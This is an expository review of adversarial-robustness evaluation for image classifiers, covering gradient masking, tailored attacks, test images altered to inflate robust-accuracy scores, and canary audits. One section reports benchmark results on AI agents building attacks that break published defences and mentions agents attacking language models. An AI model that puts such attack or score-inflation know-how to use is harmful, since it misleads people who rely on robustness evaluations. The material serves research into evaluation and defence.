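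The strongest example on CIFAR-10 used classifiers already adversarially trained at a small budget of 2/255. Boytsov and colleagues attacked 500 images at 8/255. The table gives the accuracy left after each successive attack, then the result of a separate tailored attack.

| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 94.4 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 92.6 | 93.8 |
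| All gradient-based attacks | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Square Attack added | 41.0 | 90.8 |
| Tailored attack | 15.2 | 18.2 |

At the time, the best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 71.1%, so a score of 90.8% alone should have raised suspicion. RobustBench excludes randomised models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one, and Boytsov and colleagues say they did so before realising that the attack could fail. The software prints an easily missed warning and recommends a version for randomised models. That version contains only gradient-based attacks, and the researchers added Square Attack back for their tests.

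Their experiments with ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks separate the effect of the front end from that of the random choice. The last column gives accuracy under a version of PGD that bypasses the front end.

| Defence | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0 | 1 | not needed |
| One model with front end | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three models | 2 | 76 | not needed |
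| Random choice of three models with front ends | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end defeats PGD and the random choice defeats Square Attack, but neither defeats both. A defence that combines them defeats both attacks, even though it has almost no robustness.

Boytsov and colleagues show that the front end masks gradients but do not identify the exact mechanism. A simple function illustrates how an almost invisible change to the image might mask them. Suppose the front end turns a colour value v into v + 0.1 · sin(30v). The value never changes by more than a tenth of a level, but the derivative is 1 + 3 · cos(30v), which swings between −2 and 4. Wherever the derivative is negative, PGD moves the colour value in the wrong direction. A real front end mixes many colour values, but it could work in a similar way. Training may favour such wiggles because the classifier is frozen, which makes it easier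 for the front end to disrupt the training attack than to make the images safe.

Square Attack compares the correct class's lead before and after each change to the image. If the defence picks a model at random for each query, the two readings may come from different models. If the lead is 2.0 on model A, 2.6 on B and 3.2 on C, the attack may already have recorded 2.0 as its best result. A useful change then lowers all three leads by 0.1, but the attack keeps it only if the next reading comes from A, because 2.5 and 3.1 are both higher than 2.0. The attack therefore rejects most useful changes after one low reading. Averaging many readings would presumably help but would take many more queries.

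PGD is more effective because the three models share an architecture, and a perturbation that fools one usually fools the others. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three different architectures without front ends, accuracy under ordinary PGD was about 65%. AutoAttack with averaged gradients lowered it to between 29% and 47%, depending on the training budget, so randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack.

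The tailored attack works because the front end's output is nearly identical to its input. One version applies BPDA to the front end. The other uses APGD to compute adversarial examples for the bare classifiers and then feeds them to the full defence, which gave the 18.2% above. Both are simple, but the attacker has to know that the front end is there and that it barely changes its input.

### AI agents as attackers

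Many defences never face a tailored attack, partly because designing one takes expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, language models that can run code and revise their work, could design these attacks instead.

The benchmark's main part contains 51 implementations of published defences, either the original research code or other researchers' reimplementations. The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code, and got the methods from 46 of those papers to run. They added 24 defences that two researchers had rewritten as readable exercises for a self-study course. An agent receives the code, a working version of the classifier, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered images within the budget, and a program measures the classifier's accuracy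 on them. The agent breaks a defence if it pushes accuracy below half the clean accuracy.

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Defences in research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models are almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many of the defences in research code. Success on the exercises, where the code is tidier, is therefore weak evidence of success on research code.

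In the first version of their paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) recorded where the agents got stuck across four stages: running the classifier, making it differentiable, attacking it with FGSM, and extending that attack to PGD. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the agent completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version did not have. Other failures concerned the attack itself. When gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the agent never found the right fix.

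The agents scored 37%, but some of the other 63% of defences may also be breakable. The collection includes a few variants of adversarial training, some of which may be robust enough to stay above the halfway line against any attack, so the agents did not necessarily miss 63% of the possible breaks. The halfway rule is also crude. The PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues would narrowly count as unbroken, because its 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack is just over half its clean accuracy of 87.14%. The dummy-class network would pass under AutoAttack but fail under DAWA.

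These scores are also out of date. The latest model on the benchmark's public results page is Claude Sonnet 3.7, and no result for a 2026 model seems to have appeared. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents whose attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The 2025 figures are therefore better read as a minimum for what agents can do now than as a current estimate. If agents can now break most weak defences in research code, the effort of building a tailored attack is no longer a good reason to skip it.

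### Comparable scores and overfitting to the test

A network's score under a tailored attack depends partly on the evaluator's skill and patience, which makes such scores hard to compare. A defence that experts have studied for months may score lower than a worse one that nobody has examined. The people who design a new defence usually also design the attack on it, and they have little incentive to keep improving the attack once the score looks good. Using the same attack on every network lets readers rank the results and prevents anyone from making a network look good by attacking it half-heartedly.

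Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They recommend that papers concentrate on attacks designed for the defence being tested and move the others to an appendix. They also argue that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand. AI agents may eventually disprove this.

Neither of the two cases above required any intent to deceive. Boytsov and colleagues built their defence to study the problem, and nothing in the work on dummy classes suggests that its designers meant to fool AutoAttack. But researchers try many designs and settings and keep those that score well, which selects for weaknesses the test misses. When Wang and colleagues began the dummy-class phase at epoch 100 instead of 105, the difference between the PGD-10 and AutoAttack scores grew to as much as 20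 points. The published setting avoids that visible failure but still has the weakness that AutoAttack could not detect.

A fixed attack remains useful as a minimum requirement. Boytsov and colleagues still consider automatic evaluation a good baseline, and a network that fails AutoAttack needs no further test. A fixed attack can also reasonably rank networks that differ only in size, data or training schedule, since their gradients are likely to mislead it to a similar extent. The ranking becomes unreliable when one network has an extra component, such as additional outputs, a detector, a front end or a random choice, because the attack was not designed for that component.

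Evaluators can make results more comparable by reporting both scores and attacking the undefended baseline with equal effort. Mixup inference, for example, scores 43.9% under a tailored attack, but the baseline scores 42.5%, so the defence added almost nothing. The comparison between dummy classes and plain PGD-AT is less even, because the first score comes from DAWA-mt and the second from AutoAttack. Still, researchers have attacked PGD-AT for years and usually lowered its scores by only a few points, so it is unlikely to have a hidden flaw large enough to close the 17-point gap.

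## Test images chosen or altered to change the score

Robust accuracy depends on the test images as well as on the attack. Altering the images before the test can raise the score by 30 points, even with the same network, attack and budget. The alterations can be as small as those of an ordinary attack, so a person would probably not notice them.

### Hypocritical examples

The first work on this problem concerned clean accuracy. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, reversed the usual adversarial example. They took an image that the network misclassifies and looked for a small change that makes the answer correct:

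f(x) ≠ y,  f(x + δ) = y,  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

They call x + δ a hypocritical example, because it hides a fault that will reappear when the network classifies unaltered images. Finding one takes only a change of sign in PGD, so that each step lowers the loss for the correct label instead of raising it.

With a budget of 8/255, these changes raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 100%. They also raised the accuracy of a second network, trained on random labels, from 9.8%, about what guessing would achieve, to 100%.

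Adversarial training partly protects a network against these image changes. The changes corrected about 81% of a PGD-AT network's errors, raising its accuracy from 84.08% to 96.92%, and about 75% of the errors of a TRADES network. Changes aimed at the correct class succeeded much more often than changes aimed at any other fixed class, presumably because the network often ranks the correct class second.

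Tao and colleagues also proposed a training method against hypocritical examples, called THRM (trade-off for hypocritical risk minimization). Its loss is

CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x_hyp)),

where x_hyp is the image within the budget that has the lowest loss for the correct label. The formula looks like that of TRADES, but the perturbation helps the network instead of hurting it. A THRM network therefore never trains on perturbations chosen to cause errors, and its resistance to ordinary attacks is a by-product. With λ = 5 on CIFAR-10, it had 91.25% clean accuracy and only 23.32% accuracy under PGD.

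### Two-faced examples

Tao and colleagues left open whether someone could inflate robust accuracy in the same way. Zhou and colleagues showed that it is possible, using what they call two-faced examples:

x_tf = x + argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of { max over ‖t‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ + t) ≠ y} }

Here δ is the alteration a manipulator makes before the test, and t is the perturbation the tester's attack adds afterwards. The manipulator looks for a δ for which no t succeeds.

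Suppose an image has a single colour value, and the network answers "cat" for any value below 125. A picture of a cat has the value 120. The tester's attack can change the value by up to 8 levels, so it raises the value to 128 and causes an error. If a manipulator first lowers the value to 112, the same attack can raise it only to 120, and the network still answers "cat".

A two-faced example must be at least 8 levels from both ends of the correct region, so it can exist only where that region is at least 16 levels wide. If the network also stops answering "cat" below 110, the correct region runs from 110 to 125 and is too narrow to contain one.

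Real images have thousands of values, so Zhou and colleagues approximate the formula by alternating between two searches. They replace the error indicator with cross-entropy loss and repeat these steps:

1. Keep the alteration δ fixed and use PGD to find the perturbation t that raises the loss most.
2. Keep that t fixed and use PGD to find the δ that lowers the loss most at x + δ + t.

A single round could protect the image against one perturbation but leave it open to another, so the next round searches for the new weak point and adjusts δ again.

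The manipulator needs access to the trained network, the test images and their labels, and must be able to replace the images before the test. The manipulator does not change the network's weights or the tester's code.

### Scores on original and altered images

The table compares training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. FAT is friendly adversarial training, and the scores are accuracies in per cent under PGD-20.

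| Training method | Original images | Two-faced images | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.72 | 82.81 | 31.09 | 1.60 |
| TRADES | 52.95 | 80.19 | 27.24 | 1.51 |
| MART | 53.30 | 82.21 | 28.91 | 1.54 |
| FAT | 57.30 | 83.74 | 26.44 | 1.46 |
| THRM | 23.87 | 75.54 | 51.67 | 3.16 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the FAT network as a ResNet-18, but they report the same scores for it as for a FAT network downloaded from RobustBench. The two are probably the same network, so the higher starting score may not come from the training method.

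Hypocritical examples, which are altered only so that the network classifies them correctly, produce most of the same effect. They raised the PGD-AT network's robust accuracy to 78.58%, because pushing an image towards its correct class usually moves it away from the decision boundary. They raised THRM's robust accuracy only to 40.09%, so the manipulator gains a lot by anticipating the tester's attack on that network.

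The next table extends the comparison to other datasets. Each pair gives the score on original images and then on two-faced images.

| Dataset | PGD-AT | Points | Ratio | TRADES | Points | Ratio | THRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.72 / 82.81 | 31.1 | 1.60 | 52.95 / 80.19 | 27.2 | 1.51 | 23.87 / 75.54 |
| SVHN | 41.23 / 79.99 | 38.8 | 1.94 | 55.49 / 86.70 | 31.2 | 1.56 | unclear |
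| CIFAR-100 | 28.85 / 55.31 | 26.5 | 1.92 | 29.98 / 56.41 | 26.4 | 1.88 | 19.04 / 56.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.99 / 46.72 | 24.7 | 2.12 | 21.77 / 47.18 | 25.4 | 2.17 | 19.28 / 46.37 |

The THRM entry for SVHN is missing because its published values, 13.53 and 56.46, also appear as a CIFAR-100 result in another of the paper's tables. One of the two entries is presumably a copying error.

The gap in points is largest on SVHN and smallest on Tiny-ImageNet. As a ratio, it is largest on Tiny-ImageNet, where the score more than doubles, and smallest on CIFAR-10. The gap in points measures how many test images change from failing to passing. The ratio divides the inflated score by the unmanipulated one, so it can be large just because the unmanipulated score is low. A doubled score is therefore not evidence that the manipulation worked better. Someone deciding whether a network passes a fixed threshold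 needs the gap in points.

The SVHN figure for PGD-AT is also partly due to a weak network. Its clean accuracy was 81.33%, while Tao and colleagues got 93.37% clean accuracy and 56.29% robust accuracy with the same method and architecture. TRADES also has its largest gap in percentage points on SVHN, but by a smaller margin.

### The ceiling at clean accuracy

However clever the manipulator, an exact attack would keep the inflated score at or below the network's clean accuracy on the original images. The reason is that the tester's perturbation can undo the manipulator's. If the manipulator has added δ, the tester may choose t = −δ, which has the same size and so fits the same budget. Then

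x + δ + t = x + δ − δ = x,

and the tester is back at the original image. If the network misclassifies the original, the attack has succeeded. In the one-value example, take a second cat picture with the value 127, which the network gets wrong. Lowering it by 8 gives 119 and a correct answer, but the tester can raise it by 8 again.

The best score a manipulator can achieve on altered images is at least the true robust accuracy, since the manipulator can leave any image unchanged. If the tester's budget is at least as large as the manipulator's, that score is also at most the clean accuracy on the original images.

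The PGD-AT network for CIFAR-10 had a two-faced score of 82.81%, only 1.16 points below its clean accuracy of 83.97%, which was the highest score it could have received. The other PGD-AT and TRADES networks in the table above also scored within 1.4 points of their clean accuracy.

A score above the ceiling means that the attack was weak or that there was a mistake. Zhou and colleagues measured 84.79% on two-faced images when they tested the same kind of network with DI-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer between networks. If the clean accuracy was still 83.97%, DI-FGSM failed to find the original picture, which was an adversarial example, for at least 0.8% of the images. Under the ℓ2 norm, Square Attack left 93.20% accuracy on a network with 89.39% clean accuracy, so it missed an adversarial example for at least 3.8% of the images.

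One ℓ2 entry for Tiny-ImageNet is too far above the ceiling for this explanation to be convincing. It lists PGD-AT at 73.79% on two-faced images, although the network's clean accuracy was 60.96%. It also lists robust accuracy on the original images as 60.01%, which would mean that the attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The published numbers were probably put in the wrong rows.

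### Two-faced risk and adversarial risk

Zhou and colleagues define two-faced risk as the share of images for which a successful alteration exists, which is the best score a manipulator could obtain. Adversarial risk is 1 minus true robust accuracy, and natural risk is 1 minus clean accuracy.

Their theorem linking the three follows from sorting the test images into three groups:

- Images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation make up a share of 1 − R_adv. They all count towards the two-faced risk, because δ = 0 works.
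- Images that the network misclassifies untouched make up a share of R_nat. None of them count, because the tester can return to the original.
- Images that the network gets right untouched but wrong under some perturbation make up the remaining share, R_adv − R_nat. Suppose the manipulator can protect a fraction s of them.

Adding up the groups gives

R_tf = (1 − R_adv) + s · (R_adv − R_nat),

and multiplying out gives the published form, R_tf = 1 − (1 − s) · R_adv − s · R_nat. In terms of accuracy it is easier to read:

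inflated score = robust accuracy + s · (clean accuracy − robust accuracy).

The fraction s is the manipulator's success rate. For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 it was 31.09/32.25, or 96%.

The formula also explains the order of the datasets. When s is close to 1, the gap in points is nearly clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, and the ratio is nearly clean accuracy divided by robust accuracy. The order on both measures therefore follows from accuracies that were fixed before anyone altered an image.

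Zhou and colleagues suggest that THRM has some resistance to two-faced attacks, yet its score rose by almost 52 points, more than that of any other method. Its clean accuracy was 91.25% and its robust accuracy 23.87%, so 67.38% of the test images were classified correctly but fragile. The manipulation protected 77% of these, which added 51.67 points to the score. It protected a larger share of PGD-AT's fragile images, 96%, but PGD-AT had less than half as many, at 32.25% of the test images.

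Even the lower success rate is not clearly a strength. By this measure, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 would be the most resistant network, since its robust accuracy rose only from 0.00% to 0.02%. The regions it classifies correctly are so thin that almost no image the manipulator can reach is 8 levels from the edge in every direction. THRM widens these regions somewhat. When Zhou and colleagues raised its λ from 1 to 100, robust accuracy on the original images rose from 4.53% to 43.90%, and the success rate rose from 39% to 95%, though not steadily.

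### Altered images under stronger attacks

Zhou and colleagues call the scores on original images "actual" or "real" robustness, but they measured these scores with PGD-20, so they are also upper bounds on true robustness. For the network that Carmon and colleagues trained with unlabelled images, Zhou and colleagues report 62.60% accuracy under PGD-20, while RobustBench reports 59.53% under AutoAttack.

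Stronger attacks also reduce accuracy on the altered images, sometimes by more than on unaltered ones. The best evidence comes from work that used nearly the same min-max formula for a benign purpose. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2021) considers people who upload photographs that someone may tamper with on the way. The user's software changes the photograph slightly before upload so that later tampering is less likely to fool the classifier. Because the user hasn't supplied a label, the software uses the classifier's prediction instead.

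The table combines their results with those of Zhou and colleagues. The success rate is the fraction s, calculated from the other columns. The budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Source and dataset | Test attack | Original images | Altered images | Clean accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-20 | 51.72 | 82.81 | 83.97 | 96% |
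| Zhou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | FAB, targeted | 48.60 | 77.39 | 83.97 | 81% |
| Moon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-20 | 54.59 | 86.23 | 86.72 | 98% |
| Moon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 51.68 | 81.70 | 86.72 | 86% |
| Moon and colleagues, ImageNet | PGD-20 | 32.03 | 55.79 | 56.24 | 98% |
| Moon and colleagues, ImageNet | AutoAttack | 27.52 | 47.14 | 56.24 | 68% |

Success rates close to 100% therefore come partly from testing with PGD, the attack that the alteration is designed to resist. On ImageNet, AutoAttack succeeded on many images that had seemed protected. But scores remain heavily inflated under every attack. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 31.6 points under PGD-20 and 30.0 points under AutoAttack, so switching to AutoAttack, the standard test, would do little to correct scores on altered images.

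Moon and colleagues regard their higher score as real protection, while Zhou and colleagues regard theirs as false, and both are right about their own setting. In Moon's, the user's photograph is altered before it reaches the classifier, so its added robustness is useful. In Zhou's, only the test images are altered. The network receives unaltered images once deployed, and on those it has only its original robustness.

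### Whether more robust networks are more vulnerable

Zhou and colleagues state in their abstract that models with higher adversarial robustness tend to be more vulnerable to two-faced attacks. Their evidence is that two-faced risk rises as adversarial risk falls.

Part of that relationship follows from the definition. Two-faced risk counts images that were already robust, so a network with perfect robust accuracy would have a two-faced risk of 100%, and the inflation, which is the gap between the two scores, would be zero.

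Their own measurements on TRADES networks for CIFAR-10 allow a better test. β is the weight of the KL term, and the last column is the gap in points.

| β | Clean accuracy | Original images, PGD-20 | Two-faced images, PGD-20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.84 | 50.97 | 84.79 | 33.82 |
| 5 | 81.79 | 52.92 | 81.11 | 28.19 |
| 10 | 78.36 | 52.82 | 77.93 | 25.11 |
| 20 | 74.32 | 51.39 | 73.97 | 22.58 |
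| 40 | 70.16 | 49.51 | 69.76 | 20.25 |
| 100 | 64.58 | 46.34 | 64.18 | 17.84 |

The inflated score follows clean accuracy, staying within about a point of it in every row. The networks with β = 2 and β = 20 have almost the same robust accuracy, yet their inflated scores differ by almost 11 points. Raising β beyond 10 lowers both clean and robust accuracy, which produces the pattern that Zhou and colleagues observed.

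Published networks show the opposite of the claimed pattern. Of the eight that Zhou and colleagues took from RobustBench, the least robust had the largest gap, with its score rising from 46.87% to 81.71%, and the most robust had the smallest, with a rise from 68.59% to 88.70%. This is expected if clean accuracy is the ceiling, because a network whose robust accuracy is already close to its clean accuracy has little room for its score to rise.

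A narrower version of the claim holds up. A network must have some robustness before anyone can exaggerate it much, because two-faced examples need wide regions that the network classifies correctly, and ordinary training doesn't produce such regions. Among adversarially trained networks, the success rate under PGD is already near its maximum, and further robustness mostly shrinks the gap between apparent and true robustness.

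### Transfer between networks

A manipulator without access to a network's weights can still inflate its score by making the images with a different network. Zhou and colleagues made two-faced examples with one PGD-AT network and tested them on another. A ResNet-18 scored 51.72% on the original CIFAR-10 images, 73.55% on images made with a VGG-16 network, and 71.62% on images made with a WideResNet-28-10. These increases were roughly two-thirds as large as the increase from images made with the ResNet-18 itself.

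Transfer to a very different design was weaker. An MLP, a simple network without convolutions, scored 27.51% on the original images and 32.04% on images made with the ResNet-18. Images made with the MLP raised the ResNet-18's score to 58.18%.

If someone altered a shared test set using one robust network, the changes would transfer, raising the scores of many other robust networks, including ones trained later. The scores would still differ between networks, so the ranking might look plausible even though every figure was too high.

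### Training with a larger budget

As a countermeasure, Zhou and colleagues train networks with PGD-AT at a larger perturbation budget than the test uses. For the networks below, the alterations and the test attacks both have a budget of 8/255. The original table is captioned CIFAR-10, but its first row exactly matches the paper's CIFAR-100 results, so the data are almost certainly from CIFAR-100.

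| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Original images | Two-faced images | Gap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 56.51 | 28.85 | 55.31 | 26.46 | 95.7% |
| 12/255 | 51.62 | 30.53 | 51.25 | 20.72 | 98.2% |
| 16/255 | 43.07 | 29.20 | 42.85 | 13.65 | 98.4% |
| 20/255 | 35.32 | 26.42 | 35.26 | 8.84 | 99.3% |

The gap shrinks by two-thirds, but the manipulator's success rate doesn't fall. Training with a larger budget lowers clean accuracy, which is the highest score the manipulator can reach, and the manipulator still reaches it. At 20/255, the network has lost 21 points of clean accuracy and is slightly less robust than before. The step to 12/255 is easier to justify because it raises robust accuracy by 1.7 points, though it lowers clean accuracy by 4.9. But using a larger training budget to defend against test-set tampering makes the network worse to solve a problem in the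 data.

### Securing the test set

Protecting the images is simpler. A tester who uses a public dataset such as CIFAR-10 can download it from the official source and compare its checksum with the published one. A checksum is a short code computed from the file, and it almost certainly changes if even one pixel does. The manipulation has no effect if the tester attacks the original images.

Tao and colleagues likewise urge practitioners to protect the integrity of verification data, and give examples where this is harder. A company may collect test images from the internet and check every label by hand, but this does not reveal small changes to pixels. A self-driving car may have to pass a test on a designated road, where someone posing as a cleaner could alter a stop sign. In such cases the tester may never have had an unaltered original. Testers can reduce the opportunity for tampering by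 recording the images themselves and storing checksums as soon as they collect them.

Recovering the original images from the altered ones is difficult. Moon and colleagues tried running their alteration procedure backwards, which worked well when the procedure had started from the original image but poorly when it had started from a random point nearby. With random starts, about 80% of the reconstructions in an ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10 lay near the edge of the perturbation budget around the true original.

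Unusually high clean accuracy can reveal the manipulation. The two-faced images raised the PGD-AT network's clean accuracy from 83.97% to 95.89%, which would look odd for a ResNet-18 trained this way. A careful manipulator could keep it at 83.97% by altering only images that the network already classifies correctly. The misclassified images cannot add to the score under a good attack anyway.

A tester who has only suspect images can also double the attack budget. If each image was altered by at most 8 levels, every point within 8 levels of the original lies within 16 levels of the altered image. An exact attack at 16/255 would therefore cover the whole region that a test on the original images would search, and the measured accuracy could not exceed the true robust accuracy at 8/255. But a network whose score was never inflated would also score far lower at 16/255, so the test gives a pessimistic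 figure, not a corrected one.

### Canary audits

Choosing or altering images can also make a network look weaker. Jung and Szyller do this deliberately to find weak points, by altering the training set instead of the test set. They adapt their method from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records called canaries in the training data and check what can be learned about them from the trained model.

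In their robustness audit, a canary is a training image with a wrong label. The procedure on CIFAR-10 has four steps:

1. Train a reference network on the unmodified data and find, for each correctly classified training image, the wrong class with the highest logit.
2. Estimate how far an attack could push the margin m between the correct class and that rival, using the score m − ε‖∇m‖₁. Select the 1% of images with the lowest scores.
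3. Replace the correct labels of these 500 images with the rival classes and train a new network from scratch.
4. Take the canaries that the new network assigns to their planted labels, and run 20 steps of PGD towards the original labels.

The score in the second step depends on both the size of the margin and how quickly an attack can reduce it. Suppose one image has a margin of 1.2 that an attack can reduce by 0.25 per level, and another has a margin of 0.5 that an attack can reduce by only 0.05 per level. At 8 levels their scores are 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the audit selects the first image despite its larger margin.

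With PGD-AT, the new network learned 337 of the 500 planted labels (67.40%). The recovery attack restored the original label for 307 of those 337 images (91.10%). An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified test images. Jung and Szyller take the difference as evidence of weaknesses that standard evaluation misses.

The two rates measure different events on different images. Ordinary attack success is the chance that a perturbation turns a correct answer on a new image into a wrong one. Recovery is the success rate of a hypocritical attack, which is the chance that a perturbation turns a planted wrong answer on a selected training image back into the right one. Recovery should be compared with the share of the network's ordinary errors that a perturbation can correct, and Tao and colleagues could correct about 81% of those for PGD-AT. The canaries are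 therefore about 10 points easier to reverse than ordinary mistakes. The 54-point gap comes from comparing recovery with ordinary attack success.

The same comparison changes the conclusion about TRADES. The fifth column is the share of all planted canaries that the network learned and the attack then reversed, calculated by multiplying the third and fourth columns. The last column comes from the accuracies that Tao and colleagues published.

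| Method | Ordinary attack success | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered | Learned and recovered | Ordinary errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% | 81% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% | not reported |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% | 75% |

For TRADES, the attack recovered canaries less often than Tao and colleagues corrected ordinary errors. The networks come from different training runs, so a difference of a few points means little, but this comparison shows no sign of an extra weakness. The ranking of the methods also depends on which canaries are counted, since PGD-AT looks worst when the rate includes only learned canaries but best when it includes all planted ones.

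A network that fits a wrongly labelled image has to assign the wrong class to a small region among images of the original class, so a small perturbation can move the image out of that region and change the prediction. This fragility has little to do with how the audit selects its images. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that adversarial error rises sharply as networks fit more random labels, while ordinary test error grows much more slowly. Adversarial training makes such regions harder to form because the network must also fit small perturbations of each image. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) notes earlier findings that adversarially trained networks tend not to memorise wrong labels.

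Jung and Szyller's control experiment fits this explanation. When they chose both the images and the wrong labels at random, the PGD-AT network learned only 15 of the 500 canaries (3%). The attack recovered 12 of those 15 (80%). Fifteen images are too few for a precise estimate, but the rate is close to the 81% for ordinary errors. Careful selection seems mainly to increase the number of canaries the network learns, and it adds perhaps ten points to the recovery rate.

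The audit does add information about distance. For PGD-AT, the attack recovered 61.13% of the learned canaries at 4/255, half the usual budget, which a single score at 8/255 would not show. Jung and Szyller also moved the canaries closer to the boundary and retrained, which raised the recovery rate for TRADES from 64.29% to 73.81% after two rounds. This result is less informative, since images placed near a boundary should be easier to push across it.

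None of this lowers a published robust accuracy. The audited network was trained on different labels from the network someone would deploy, and its accuracy on the standard test was 51.31%, compared with 49.43% without canaries. A recovery rate would be more informative about a defence if auditors also ran the same attack on the same network's ordinary misclassified training images and reported how much easier the canaries were to reverse.

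## How the gap varies with dataset, number of classes and perturbation size

A robust accuracy of 50% can mean different things on different datasets. MNIST's pixels are nearly black and white, so a network can learn a defence that works under one norm but only makes adversarial examples harder to find under others. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have so many classes that attacks rarely try every class as a target. Perturbation budgets and the number of test images also vary between datasets.

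### Threshold filters on MNIST

Most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so rounding every value at 0.5 restores the original picture. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that the network of Mądry and colleagues, which keeps 88.79% accuracy at this budget, does not do much better than rounding.

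A network can learn a similar trick through adversarial training. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes max(0, v − 0.3) for a pixel value v. Its output is 0 for any v up to 0.3, so no permitted change to a black pixel affects the output, and this robustness is real under the ℓ∞ norm.

Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. Turning four black pixels white has an ℓ2 length of 2, while raising all 784 pixels by 0.3 has a length of 8.4. The four white pixels pass the threshold and may change the prediction. But the filter masks the gradient because the unit's derivative is zero at v = 0, so a gradient attack that starts at the original image has no information about this effect.

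Schott and colleagues therefore used decision-based attacks, which need only the predicted class. One of them, the Pointwise Attack, scatters black and white pixels over the image until the network misclassifies it. It then resets the changed pixels one by one, keeping each reset that leaves the image misclassified. When such attacks were included, the network of Mądry and colleagues could be fooled by ℓ2 perturbations as small as those that fool undefended networks, and by changing as few pixels.

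Training against several norms at once does not solve the problem. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an MNIST network on gradient-based ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. It learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks and appeared to resist the other two, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. The training attacks were strong and multi-step, so here multi-step adversarial training itself produced gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks instead, which would require a lot of computation.

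Masking accounts for only part of that low score, because robustness to one norm can conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a toy task with two classes, where one strong feature usually matches the label and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. An ℓ∞ attack can shift all the weak features at once, so a classifier that resists it must rely on the strong one. An ℓ1 attack can use its whole budget to reverse the strong feature. For suitable budgets, every classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on several kinds of perturbation usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than networks trained on one.

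A second group found the same masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that MNIST networks trained on several norms were reasonably robust to gradient-based attacks, but those with threshold filters tended to be vulnerable to decision-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. This is a correlation across trained networks, but it fits the mechanism above.

Croce and Hein's re-evaluation does not show that MNIST inflates ℓ∞ scores more than other datasets do. It includes six training methods tested on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The drop from the reported score to the AutoAttack score was larger on MNIST for three of them and smaller for the other three. PGD-AT lost 1.1 points on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10, while neural level sets lost 6.5 on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10.

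Drops in percentage points can look small on MNIST because the scores are so high. The neural level sets network fell from a reported 97.35% to 90.85%, so its error rate more than tripled, from 2.65% to 9.15%. The ranking of attacks also differs between the datasets. On CIFAR-10, nine targeted runs of APGD nearly always beat the untargeted version with five random restarts. On MNIST, the untargeted version did better on six of the nine networks, and Square Attack usually beat both. Flat regions like those around a threshold could explain this, since a new starting point helps more there than a new target.

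### What a large number of classes does to an attack

A targeted attack tries one wrong class at a time, so the compute needed to try them all grows with the number of classes. With 100-step APGD, trying every wrong class takes 1,800 passes per image on CIFAR-10, 19,800 on CIFAR-100 and about 200,000 on ImageNet. AutoAttack tries at most nine target classes, which is 9% of the wrong classes on CIFAR-100 and 0.9% on ImageNet.

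An untargeted attack takes the same compute for any number of classes, but it is less thorough when there are more. One reason is that cross-entropy becomes a poorer guide to errors. With K classes, the loss can reach almost log K while the network still classifies the image correctly. This limit is 2.3 for ten classes, 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000. An attack on an ImageNet network therefore has far more room to raise the loss by spreading probability over many wrong classes without any of them overtaking the correct one. Margin-based losses avoid this problem, but they target the wrong class with the highest logit, which is less likely to be the easiest one to reach when there are more classes.

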